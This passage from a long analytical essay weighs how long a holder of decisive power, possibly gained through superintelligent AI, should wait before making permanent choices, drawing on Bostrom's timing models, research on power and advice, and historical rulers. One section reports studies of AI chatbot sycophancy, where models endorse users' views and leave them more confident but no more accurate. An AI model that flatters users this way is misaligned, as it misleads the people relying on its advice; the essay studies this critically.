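| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, and extra years matter less to people who already have many | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

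Bostrom's assumption about the death rate makes these waits too short. A constant rate of 1 in 40 a year would mean more than 200 million deaths in the first year, over three times the real number. People have about 40 years left on average, but most will die near the end of that time rather than at a steady rate. With the real rate of about 0.75%, the same formula gives a wait of roughly eleven years, instead of eight months, when the risk starts at 20%. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but the correction is still large.

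The paper made some readers angry. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom read it as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he belongs to the group whose interests the model is supposed to serve, and he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. Another critic said that under the simple model, a deal that killed 97% of people and gave the rest enormously long lives would be acceptable. Bostrom answered that he meant the 97% figure only as the point at which average life expectancy stops rising, not as an acceptable risk, and that he doesn't think existing people's lifespans are all that matters. Many of those people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and the model leaves these wishes out.

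### How the answer depends on whose lives count

Bostrom's two papers can lead to very different advice about the same danger. Suppose the risk of killing everyone starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. If only people alive today count, the best wait is eight months, using Bostrom's death rate. If a possible billion years of future people also count, and there are no other dangers, the best wait is about 160 years. By then the risk is around one in a hundred million, and another year of safety work would gain less than the year of delay would lose.

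Other dangers shorten the wait. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an unrelated catastrophe that only the launch could prevent. Someone who counts future people would then do best to wait about 29 years and accept a risk at launch of just under 1%. With the corrected death rate, someone who counts only the living would wait about 11 years and accept a risk of 6%. The two views still disagree, but the gap is much smaller than the one between "eight months" and "ten million years".

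People alive now also have conflicting interests. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the very poor have less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one, while the young and healthy can wait with less risk. If the worst-off people count for more, as many moral views hold, the best launch date is earlier. Whoever holds decisive power has a personal stake in the timing too. They might find the arguments for speed more convincing at 85 than at 30, so they should probably let people of other ages check their reasoning.

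### Making the wait cheaper

A holder of decisive power can change some of these numbers. In Bostrom's more detailed model, safety work goes fastest just after the AI first exists, when researchers can test the real system. In one version, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, at 25% for the next year and more slowly after that. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, but it rises to 6.3 years if the death rate has already fallen to that of healthy 20-year-olds. With a starting risk of 80%, the same drop in the death rate lengthens the best pause from 6.3 years to 18.

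If a holder can slow ageing with tools that people already understand, far fewer people will die while everyone thinks about the dangerous decisions. Safe medical progress therefore allows more time for those decisions. This is a reason to start medical research early, in addition to the lives that the research saves directly.

Testing also helps, and it can sometimes shorten the wait. Bostrom added imperfect safety tests to the model and let the launch date depend on their results, so systems that kept passing could launch early and systems that kept failing had to wait. In one scenario, this delayed the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and cut the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, with faster safety progress in the later years, it brought the launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raised the risk. A holder who fixes a date in advance, even a cautious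 one, can't adjust it in response to test results.

Bostrom stresses that nobody can really set the date of superintelligence, since rivals may cheat or move their work elsewhere. Someone with decisive power comes close to being able to, but he sees a different danger for them. A person who has decided to go swimming may stand at the edge of cold water and keep thinking "not yet". Competition would normally end this kind of delay, but a single dominant actor could keep postponing forever. The holder can guard against this by writing down at the start what evidence would be enough to act on, and by asking somebody else to judge when it has arrived.

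## Whether power spoils the holder's judgement and the advice they get

Waiting for evidence helps only if somebody reports it truthfully and the holder takes it in. In the constitution example, waiting for a trial that is right 80% of the time was worth 40, against 20 for acting at once. Suppose officials are afraid of the holder and report half of the failed trials as successes. A holder who believes them will sometimes adopt a constitution that failed its trial, which reduces the value of waiting to 30. If officials hide every failure, waiting is worth 20, the same as acting at once.

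False reports also mean that waiting is worthwhile only if the holder is less likely to become corrupt in the meantime. With honest reports, waiting stops being worthwhile once the chance of corruption reaches 14%. With half the failures hidden, the limit is about 8%. If the chance of becoming corrupt is 2% a year, the holder has about four years to think instead of more than seven.

Nobody knows how often power corrupts the people who hold it. The historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely", and added that great men are almost always bad men. But that could be because bad people are better at getting power, not because power changed them. If power does change people, each year of waiting adds to the danger, whereas if it only reveals what they were already like, the danger is as great on the first day as in the tenth year.

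### Experiments with small amounts of power

In *From Power to Action*, Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003) tested whether power makes people readier to act. They had 32 people prepare to build a Lego model, and made 13 of them managers who would direct the others and divide a bonus. Before the building started, everyone played a hand of blackjack on a computer, holding 16 points against a dealer showing a 10. Twelve of the 13 managers took another card, compared with 11 of the 19 subordinates. If one more manager had declined, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. Taking a card is the better play in that position, so the managers' readiness to act led them to the better choice.

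In the second experiment, the researchers asked people to write about a time when they had power over someone or someone had power over them. Each participant then sat in a room where a fan blew in their face. Of those who had written about having power, 69% moved the fan or turned it off, compared with 42% of the others, in a sample of 59.

In the third experiment, 155 business students did a similar writing exercise and then either gave points to a common pool or took points from one. Those who had written about having power gave an average of 5.4 points out of 10, while those who had written about an ordinary day gave 4.1. They also took slightly more from the pool, 7.2 points compared with 6.7, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that power makes people generous than that it makes them greedy.

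This fits a review by Sturm and Antonakis (2013), *Interpersonal Power*, which concludes that power's effects are not always negative. Power may change people or free them to behave as they already wanted to. Either way, someone who has just gained decisive power may find "no sudden moves" harder to follow than they would have expected.

Other experiments tested whether powerful people listen to advice. Participants estimate something, see another person's estimate, and can then revise their own. Psychologists measure the weight a participant puts on the advice, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it fully. When neither person clearly knows more, a weight of 0.5 usually works well. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) and *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) both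 used the writing exercise to make people feel powerful or powerless.

| Experiment | Participants | Weight on advice, powerful | Weight on advice, powerless |
|---|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues, value of coins in jars | 254 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| See and colleagues, university tuition fees | 126 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Tost and colleagues, value of coins in jars | 132 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

In See and colleagues' coin experiment, the advice was always the correct answer to the nearest dollar. A third group, who had written about their recent meals, gave it a weight of only 0.26. So most people listened too little whether or not they felt powerful, and power made this somewhat worse. In the tuition experiment, the powerful group's final guesses were wrong by $10,015 on average and the powerless group's by $8,748, a difference that was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

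See and colleagues also surveyed 208 people about to start a business degree, and asked their coworkers how open they were to advice. Those who reported more power at work were rated slightly less open to it, but the correlation (−0.09) was not statistically significant. It became significant (−0.12) only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as how good a leader the coworkers thought each person was.

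Tost and colleagues found a gap about five times as large as See and colleagues did with a very similar task. In another experiment, with 199 people, they told some participants that their adviser was in the top 5% of performers. Those who felt powerful ignored the expert on 56% of their judgements, and those who felt powerless on 7%. Tost and colleagues think that powerful people see an expert as a competitor, and they found that encouraging people to feel cooperative towards the adviser reduced the effect. If this explanation is right, a holder of decisive power is most likely to reject the best advisers.

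See and colleagues' smaller effect is safer to rely on than these larger results. In 2025 Harvard revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, one of the three researchers behind the larger results, after finding misconduct in other papers. Gino denies the misconduct. Many Co-Authors, a project in which Gino's collaborators state who handled the data for each joint paper, lists all four experiments in the 2012 paper as Gino's. This is not a finding against the paper, and Many Co-Authors has not checked the answers it publishes.

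### Attempts to repeat the experiments

Some results obtained with the same writing exercise have not held up when tested again. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, a 2006 paper by Galinsky and three colleagues, reported that people who felt powerful were worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. Asked to draw an E on their own forehead, they more often drew it the right way round for themselves than for a person facing them. The paper's entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications records one failed attempt to repeat the work, in 2016. In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) tried the forehead test on three groups. Only one group leaned in the expected direction, and the combined result was compatible with a moderate effect in either direction.

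In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015) tested a claim that feeling powerful makes people much better at golf. Across 603 people, they found almost no effect on motor skill. In their first experiment, participants wrote about either having power over somebody or an ordinary encounter, and rated how much they had felt in charge of that situation. The power group scored 3.5 out of 5 and the other group scored 3.3. The exercise barely separated the two groups, so we can't learn much about power from it.

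Two related techniques have also replicated poorly. FORRT's *Power Posing* lists three attempts to reproduce the effects of standing in a confident "power pose", two as failures and one as mixed. Psychologists once claimed that reading words associated with old age made people walk more slowly, but Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reports that large independent studies failed to find such effects and that researchers have mostly given up on the method. Writing about a real memory is a less subtle prompt than reading a few words, and none of these attempts retested the advice experiments. But the failures are a reason to expect the true effects to be smaller than the published ones.

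The bigger problem is that writing about power for five minutes is very different from having it. Ruling the world might change someone far more than the writing task changed these students, or that person might take much more care than a student guessing the value of some coins.

In a 2015 experiment with real money, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders divide money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could take more for themselves by shrinking the group's total. Among 478 participants, those with more followers or more freedom in how to divide the money did this more often. A second experiment followed 240 people over repeated rounds. Honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. This is some of the best laboratory evidence that power changes people as well as revealing what they are like, although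 it comes only from a game.

Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening reported in 2013 that people often kept authority in an experimental game even when they would have earned more by delegating it. FORRT's *The Lure of Authority* records a successful replication, though the replication project retested only one result from each paper. A holder who intends to give up power later has more reason to worry about this tendency than about the results of the fan and blackjack experiments.

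### What happens when a ruler dies

Historical data cover rulers with real power, but it is hard to tell which outcomes those rulers caused. A country in trouble, for instance, may choose a different sort of leader from a prosperous one. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They compared each country's growth before and after the death.

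They found that leaders matter a great deal in autocracies, especially where no legislature or party could restrain them, but found no clear effect in democracies. By their estimate, a leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which after twenty years would make a country about 35% richer than it would have been under the other. These estimates measure how much rulers differ when nobody can stop them, but not whether power made any of them worse.

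Stephanie Rizio and Ahmed Skali (2020) studied how often autocrats help their economies, using data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. They found more autocrats whose countries grew unusually slowly than would be expected by chance, but no such excess of autocrats whose countries grew unusually fast. The autocrats with fast growth had mostly taken over economies that were already growing well. The data therefore provide little evidence that benevolent autocrats cause growth, and clearer evidence that some autocrats prevent it.

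The same figures could come from a ruler who was bad from the start or from one whom power corrupted. Kostadis Papaioannou and Jan Luiten van Zanden (2015) came closer to separating the two by looking at time in office. They found that a leader's long rule was associated with slower growth and weaker institutions, most clearly in Africa and the Near East. Power making rulers worse could explain this, but so could old age, or bad governments lasting longer because they are good at repression.

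It is difficult to apply any of this to a holder without rivals, because dictators have always had rivals. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and about two-thirds of them fell to coups by insiders. Dictators do much of their damage trying to avoid being overthrown. They bribe generals, promote loyal but incompetent people and imprison capable people who might replace them. Someone with decisive power would not need to do any of this, and might therefore govern better than the historical record suggests.

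On the other hand, fear of being overthrown also restrains rulers. A dictator who lets the capital go hungry risks a riot, and one who becomes visibly insane may soon be removed. A holder of decisive power could do both and stay in charge. Economic growth is also a poor measure of a ruler, since a government can double its people's incomes while torturing its critics. The safest conclusion from these studies is that results vary greatly when one person's judgement goes unchecked, and that the bad results are easier to attribute to the ruler than the good ones.

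### What subordinates leave out

The evidence that people hide bad news from those above them is stronger than the evidence that power damages the mind. In 2003, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees and found that 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their boss. They feared being seen as troublemakers or damaging the relationship, and many thought speaking up would do no good. In 1962, William Read studied 52 pairs of managers and their superiors and found that the managers who most wanted promotion gave their superiors the least accurate picture of their problems. People who report to someone with decisive power may have more reason to hide bad news, because they could be killed for speaking up, not just dismissed or refused a promotion.

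Mao Zedong had good reason to want accurate harvest figures during the Great Leap Forward, but he made it dangerous to supply them. Officials competed to report enormous harvests, and the state took grain from the villages on the basis of these false reports. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, then later cut the figure to about 200 million. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in a private letter to Mao in July 1959, Mao removed him and began a campaign against others who held similar views. The famine went on for another two years and killed tens of millions of people.

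Ambition was a cause as well as fear. James Kung and Shuo Chen (2011) found that provincial leaders took more grain from the peasants if they were one step short of full membership of the Communist Party's Central Committee. These officials had the most to gain from impressing Mao.

A leader can also silence people without threatening them. *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, by Tost, Gino and Larrick, reports three experiments in which formal leaders who felt powerful dominated the conversation, and their teams shared less information and performed worse. Gino is also listed as having handled the data for all three, so they add less support than they seem to.

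Advisers would have less to fear if they had the "deep security" that Cotton-Barratt proposes in *So you've taken over the world*. But someone with decisive power can destroy anybody, so their promise alone can't give advisers that security.

English judges, like a ruler's advisers, could once lose their posts for displeasing the king. James I dismissed his chief justice, Edward Coke, in 1616 after Coke refused to let him interfere in cases. The Act of Settlement of 1701 let judges keep their posts during good behaviour, and a monarch who wanted to remove one needed the agreement of both houses of Parliament. This protected the judges because Parliament was strong enough to resist the king. An adviser to someone with decisive power would likewise need a protector whom the holder can't overrule, such as guards or machines that take orders only from an independent court. The holder therefore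 has to give up some power before anyone can safely tell them the truth, even if they mean to keep the rest for years.

Giving advisers security would remove their fear of the holder, but an adviser who hopes to govern a continent one day would still have a reason to flatter. Non-renewable fixed terms and a ban on later appointments would reduce that incentive. Some advisers would also flatter the holder out of sincere admiration, so at least a few should be chosen from the holder's critics.

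*So you've taken over the world* warns that even when nobody is trying to mislead the holder, the advice they find most convincing may not be the advice they most need. Someone who has hurt people on the way to power may find it painful to think about what they did, and may avoid any adviser who brings it up.

### Advisers that have nothing to fear

An AI adviser may tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy, even though it can't be jailed or promoted. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had begun to praise users for almost anything. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

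Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested eleven leading AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human respondents did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more, so they were unlikely to look for a franker adviser.

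Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found something similar for politics in experiments with 3,285 people. Talking to a sycophantic chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and raised their opinion of their own intelligence. People thought the chatbots that agreed with them were unbiased and the ones that disagreed were biased. A holder who chooses an AI because it seems impartial could easily pick a sycophantic one.

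An AI can mislead in this way without saying anything false. Suppose someone is trying to work out a rule about sets of three numbers and knows that 2, 4, 6 fits it. They guess that the rule is "even numbers in increasing order". A helpful assistant offers 6, 8, 10 and then 20, 22, 24, which also fit, and the person becomes more confident. But the real rule might be "any numbers in increasing order", and they won't find out unless somebody tries a set that breaks their guess, such as 3, 7, 8.

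Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people a version of this puzzle with AI assistants. People whose assistant gave them random examples that fit the true rule discovered it about five times as often as people who had an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot did roughly as much harm as one instructed to be sycophantic. A holder testing a theory of what the world needs would be worse off with an AI that kept finding true examples to support it than with no adviser, because they would become more confident without being any more likely to be right.

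These were short conversations with ordinary users, and developers can train a model to disagree more. A holder could also ask for the best evidence against a plan, hide which plan they prefer, or have several people put the same question to separate systems and compare the answers. These precautions take little effort and are probably good ones. But a holder who controls the training can retrain any AI whose criticism becomes too annoying, which is easier than replacing a human critic and much less likely to cause a scandal. A council should therefore control at least one of the AI advisers, and the holder should not be able to retrain it.

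### Reasons to expect better of the holder

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares links the competence needed to build a safe superintelligent AI with a willingness to limit one's own power. If he is right, evidence about students, managers and generals who seized power is a poor guide to the people who would hold decisive power.

Even a fairly strong connection between competence and restraint would leave exceptions. If both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, someone in the top 0.1% or so for competence would typically be well above average in restraint, but would still have about a 4% chance of being below average. Soares's argument is also about what the winners are like when they win, not how power might change them later. Bendahan's honest leaders began well too. And a thief could take the finished AI from its careful builders without having passed any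 test of sanity.

Some rulers have restrained themselves, as Solon did. Juan Carlos of Spain inherited most of Franco's powers in November 1975, and within about three years the country had held free elections and adopted a constitution that made his role largely ceremonial. Chiang Ching-kuo, who had run Taiwan's secret police, ended 38 years of martial law there in 1987. These cases show that power doesn't corrupt everybody beyond recovery. But both men faced public demands for change and needed the goodwill of foreign governments, so their cases are weaker evidence about someone nobody can pressure.

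No one has ever held absolute power. Even Stalin depended on officials who could be slow or incompetent, and on an army that other countries could defeat. So Acton's claim that "absolute power corrupts absolutely" extrapolates from people with less power, and the actual effect could be better or worse than that trend suggests. A holder with nothing to fear might relax and become kinder, or might lose touch with reality because nobody could make them face it.

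Not knowing the rate of corruption doesn't justify treating it as zero. Suppose a holder thinks the yearly chance of becoming corrupt is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. These figures are guesses, but they cover a wide range. The chance of corruption is then about 7% over three years and 21% over ten. In the constitution example, a three-year wait would be barely worthwhile even if officials hid half the failed trials, but a ten-year wait wouldn't be, even if they hid none.

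This evidence favours waiting a few years before making permanent decisions, but sharing some kinds of power much sooner. The first powers to share should be those a corrupt holder would use to avoid finding out the truth, such as the power to punish advisers, edit reports and retrain the AI. The evidence supports a complete handover in the first month much less strongly, because although it shows that unchecked rulers are a gamble, a hurried handover could produce another.

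The holder should also not decide whether to extend the wait. In See and colleagues' study, powerful participants were more confident in their first guesses than powerless ones, but no more accurate. If the holder still feels as fit to rule in the third year as in the first, that feeling is therefore very weak evidence that they are.

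## Whether to work out an answer before anyone holds such power

Someone who has just gained decisive power may listen badly and hear mostly good news. That is a reason to do some of the thinking beforehand, while people can still argue about it without fearing whoever holds the power. Hanson doubted this in 2008, asking whether Yudkowsky could put off the problem until it appeared, because having to answer it immediately was "very expensive" for something so unlikely.

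He gave his reasons more fully in September 2019, when AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, interviewed him about whether people should already be working to make advanced AI less dangerous. The interview was about AI risk in general, not decisive power, but most of his arguments apply to both.

### Why Hanson would wait

People will know more later, and money they save now will buy more. At 5% interest after inflation, a million dollars grows to about $4.3 million in thirty years. So anyone who wants to spend it today needs a special reason to think that early work does more good than later work.

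Hanson also thinks that people can rarely solve a problem before they have a concrete design. Engineers planning a nuclear power station ask what would happen if a pipe burst or a strut broke, and change the plans accordingly. They couldn't do this with only a vague idea of a power station. Most problems also start small. Each car crash harms only a few people, so car makers could wait for real crashes and learn from them.

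Hanson compared early work on AI to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. He thought they would have known too little about these problems to achieve anything, and that setting up a field of nuclear studies would have been equally silly. He thinks the time it takes to build a field should roughly match the time until people need it.

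Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made a similar comparison in an interview quoted in *Superintelligence 29*, the last post of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Ng said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. One reader replied that there would be clear warning before Mars became overcrowded. With dangerous AI, the reader argued, it might not be obvious when useful work becomes possible, and by then it might be too late.

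The comparison with the year 1000 works better for engineering than for politics. Nobody then could have designed a safer missile, but al-Mawardi, a jurist in Baghdad who died in 1058, wrote at length about how to choose a caliph and what makes one unfit to stay in office. A holder of decisive power has to decide whom to consult and who should take over if they go mad, which is closer to al-Mawardi's subject than to missile design. Hanson could fairly reply that al-Mawardi's book did little to restrain the military commanders who really ran Baghdad.

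Hanson's other worry was false alarms. Enthusiasts have been announcing for fifty years that the time has come to settle space, so people have learned to ignore them and may keep ignoring them when the time really comes. He thought warnings about robots had a similar history. An engineer who says a pipe *could* break keeps their reputation if it holds, but one who says it *will* break soon does not. He thought false alarms would be easier to limit with a hundred cautious experts than with a hundred thousand excited fans.

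He always wanted someone working on the problem, because somebody has to keep asking whether it is time to start. He thought ten people might be enough for general thinking about what could go wrong with AI, and a hundred probably would be. It bothered him that people who think seriously about the future gave so much of their attention to this one subject. He wanted someone to write a book about twenty possible futures, with a single chapter on AI risk.

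### One big step or many small ones

Hanson granted an exception. If the power arrives suddenly, in one place and fully formed, people can influence it only beforehand, and if nobody can tell when that will happen, they have to start preparing now. He called this argument "perfectly plausible" for anyone who accepts the scenario, but thought Yudkowsky and others greatly overestimated how likely the scenario was.

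The dispute therefore depends on what Hanson calls the "lumpiness" of innovation, meaning how much of it comes in a few big steps. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it needs only one great discovery, which is equally likely to come at any time, there is a 1 in 200 chance of it next year and about a 39% chance within a century. If it needs ten discoveries, one after another, and each takes 20 years on average, the chance within a century is about 3%. If it needs a hundred that take two years each on average, the chance is practically zero. So people should prepare at once if only one discovery remains, but can leave the work to later generations if a hundred do.

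Hanson thinks AI is much more like the hundred discoveries. His most precise evidence is that the most cited research papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and that this pattern is about the same in every field. He also mentioned records of the best locomotive in each year since about 1800, which show a few jumps but mostly steady improvement. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, was a jump, but he thought computing had seen others like it over the previous 70 years. He recalled an analysis in which AlphaGo was ahead of the trend for its date but on trend for the computing power it used.

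The citations are weak evidence about decisive power. They measure how much attention other researchers pay to a paper, and a discovery that made one laboratory unbeatable might be kept secret and so never cited. The locomotive evidence is more relevant, but it comes from a technology that couldn't help design its own successors.

Humans run the planet with brains only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, which looks like a counterexample to Hanson's view. Hanson thinks modest improvements in abilities such as watching and copying others let people pass on what they had learned, and knowledge built up over generations. He said he would change his mind if somebody found a major difference in architecture between human and ape brains, or an AI design that made a system ten or a hundred times better than its rivals.

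But his explanation supports his view less than he suggests. If a few modest improvements took one species past a threshold and eventually gave it control over all the others, then decisive power can come from small steps too. Humans took many thousands of years to gain that control, which would have been plenty of warning, but only for a rival that could understand what was happening.

Small steps can also come faster and faster. Suppose the first of the hundred discoveries takes two years and each later one takes 5% less time than the one before. The whole series then takes about 40 years instead of 200. No single discovery is a big jump, but someone who waited until fifty had been made before preparing would have less than three years left.

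### Philosophy with a deadline

Bostrom suggests postponing only some questions. He argues in the "Philosophy with a deadline" section of *Superintelligence* that a superintelligence, or even people with somewhat enhanced minds, would be better than today's thinkers at answering basic questions in science and philosophy.

*Superintelligence 29* explains that Bostrom thinks of a discovery as making information arrive earlier. If a mathematician proves a theorem that somebody else would have proved thirty years later, the world only gains those thirty years of knowing it, which for most theorems isn't worth much. He quotes a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, shows that the winner could have done something important but didn't. Bostrom would leave questions like these, which can wait, to later and better thinkers, and work now on those that people need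 to answer by a certain date, such as how to make AI safe.

A holder of unlimited power can postpone most philosophy, as Hanson advised. For example, they can leave the question of the galaxy's ideal population until they are about to fill it. But a few questions need early answers. Within the first week, the holder needs to know what to leave alone and how to tell whether an adviser is any good. If the holder is a machine, it needs some goal from the moment somebody switches it on.

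One member of the reading group thought that philosophy was already far behind, and that a world dictator who wanted to reduce the risk of extinction should slow down all of science until philosophy caught up. That may be good advice for a dictator, but nobody else can slow science so easily, and whoever becomes the dictator will need some philosophy before then.

Yudkowsky had mixed feelings about working on the final goal early. In his 2004 paper on CEV, he called arguing about it "easy, fun, and distracting" and compared it to planning the victory party before the revolution. It doesn't matter which goal a machine's makers would prefer if nobody knows how to give it a particular goal reliably. He thought choosing a good goal was harder than keeping a goal stable while a machine rewrites itself, but easier than designing a machine that doesn't wipe out humanity by accident.

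But Yudkowsky also wrote that a project can fail as easily on the last step as on the first, and that fewer fail there only because so few get that far. Many revolutionaries spend their lives writing constitutions and never win power, but in his view most of those who do win then fail to treat people well. He would therefore agree with Hanson that the final goal shouldn't get most of the effort, but he would disagree that people can leave it until they need it. A group that has built such a machine might have only months before a competitor builds another.

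In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord tried to work out which tasks are better done early. He compared people thinking about the future to a short-sighted person who sees distant things only as a blur. A researcher might spend ten years on the wrong danger, or on work that others would have done anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

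Other work gains from an early start. The sooner someone notices that a movement is heading in the wrong direction, the less effort it wastes. A person who learns a skill at 25 can use it for longer than one who learns it at 55. An hour spent recruiting people early might lead to a hundred hours of work later. Ord guessed that tasks like these could be worth ten times as much if people did them now.

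He was less sure how much weight to give to work that has to be done in order. Builders can't put up the tenth floor before the ninth, however many of them there are. Moral philosophy may be similar, because people have to publish a theory before others can find its flaws. If a good theory of whose wishes should count needs five rounds of proposals and criticism, and each round takes four years, a holder who starts on the day they gain power will have to wait 20 years for it. AI could shorten each round, but people would still need time to check its arguments.

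When Ord wrote this, experts surveyed gave an even chance of human-level AI by about 2040 or 2050, so he expected 25 to 35 years of warning. He thought the best career advice would shift during that time from recruiting and choosing priorities towards specialist research. If there is less time than he expected, the shift should come sooner.

### Promises to make before anyone wins

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that making superintelligent AI safe is not the only problem to solve before it arrives. Many people who expect such AI think it is, because a safe one could then solve the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can be left to AI. For example, there is little point in putting extra effort into searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much faster. But other problems will arrive before superintelligent AI can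 help. A small group could use moderately capable AI to take over a country, and nobody could later ask a wiser AI to undo the takeover, because the group would control that AI too.

Some solutions also work only while nobody knows who will win. If the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, each could promise to respect the other's independence and share the benefits if it wins. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country would rather be sure of 20% of the world's future power and resources than have a 20% chance of getting all of them.

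A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the future economy will be a thousand times as large as one country's economy today, and each tenfold increase in wealth is worth one unit to that country. Owning the whole future economy is then worth 3 units, and owning a fifth of it is worth about 2.3. A country with a 20% chance of winning everything, and no gain if it loses, can expect only 0.6 units without the agreement, so it should be eager to sign. But a country that already knows it has won would get 3 units by refusing and about 2.3 by signing, so it has a selfish reason to refuse.

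Hanson's ring story works the same way. He said he would consider grabbing the ring if he thought no deal was possible. The people around the pedestal can make a deal only while the ring is still there, because once one of them is wearing the ring, the others have nothing to offer. This is a stronger reason to think in advance than any worry about running out of time, because it applies even if the winner has a thousand years to think.

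A winner with decisive power could break such a deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that making the promise credible would be very challenging, although AI might help. For example, both countries could train their AI systems to refuse orders to break the agreement, and let each other's inspectors check that they had. They would then have to decide in advance how the systems should behave in unusual cases. Suppose an AI has instructions to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president orders something that may be unconstitutional. Somebody has to decide how sure the AI must be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses. If they leave that until the case arises, the president may decide.

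Agreeing early does not guarantee success. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb and discuss international control before the bomb was ready. They rejected the idea. When Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for international control in 1946, the United States already had the bomb. Stalin might have refused in 1944 as well, but no country had a bomb to give up then.

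Early rules can also stay in force long after the knowledge they were based on is out of date. The main treaty on outer space dates from 1967 and has hardly changed since. It forbids countries to claim territory in space but does not make clear whether a company owns what it mines there, which had little practical importance at the time. Hanson could use this as an example of people making rules before they knew enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse see it as a reason to get the next rules right, since they expect major new agreements on space by around 2027 and think those could last just as long. An expiry date would help with both concerns, because people could fix mistakes without persuading every country to reopen the treaty.

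### Whether to settle the theory first

In the 2022 online discussion in which Rob Bensinger explained the acute risk period, Mitchell Porter argued that researchers should work out exactly how to carry out CEV before anyone built a superhuman AI. He wanted the knowledge spread so widely that whoever built the first one would already know what to do with it. They wouldn't have to rule the world for years while looking for an answer, and it would matter less who built it first.

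Bensinger replied that there wouldn't be time. He could imagine supporting Porter's plan if he were confident that such AI was more than 200 years away. But he thought even 100 years was very unlikely, and he was mostly thinking of timelines like eight or 25 years. He expected CEV to need the equivalent of centuries of progress on questions such as how human brains represent morality. So he thought that a researcher who could work on either problem in 2022 should work on getting AI to do limited tasks safely.

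Porter agreed that AI was coming very soon but disagreed about how long the theory would take. He thought a proposal by the researcher June Ku was promising enough to build on, and that AI would soon be able to help complete it, so people would either finish the theory quickly or never finish it. Bensinger wasn't reassured that unsafe AI systems might be producing plausible arguments about how to carry out CEV. This is a strong objection, because a mistake in such an argument would be very hard to spot, and the people relying on it would be in a hurry.

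Bensinger and Hanson would both put off most work on the final question. Hanson thought the power was too far away for early work to be useful, and Bensinger thought it was too close for anyone to finish. If both are right about how timing matters, the best time to work on a full theory is when the power is close enough for the work to be useful but far enough away that someone could finish. People could easily miss that period while they argue about when the power will arrive.

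Neither of their arguments is a reason to avoid working on the easier parts of an answer. People can write a short list of things that a holder of decisive power shouldn't do in the first month without centuries of neuroscience. Cotton-Barratt has already gone further than that by setting out a timetable in a single essay.

### The forecasts since 2019

In 2019 Hanson thought that human-level AI was at least a century away, and possibly several. AI researchers often said 40 or 50 years, but he distrusted those estimates because researchers gave much later dates when asked instead when most people would lose their jobs. He preferred to ask experienced researchers how far their own specialities had come in the past 20 years, and to project forward from their answers.

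The timelines in recent forecasts are much shorter. In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In the same month, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Its forecasters all think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

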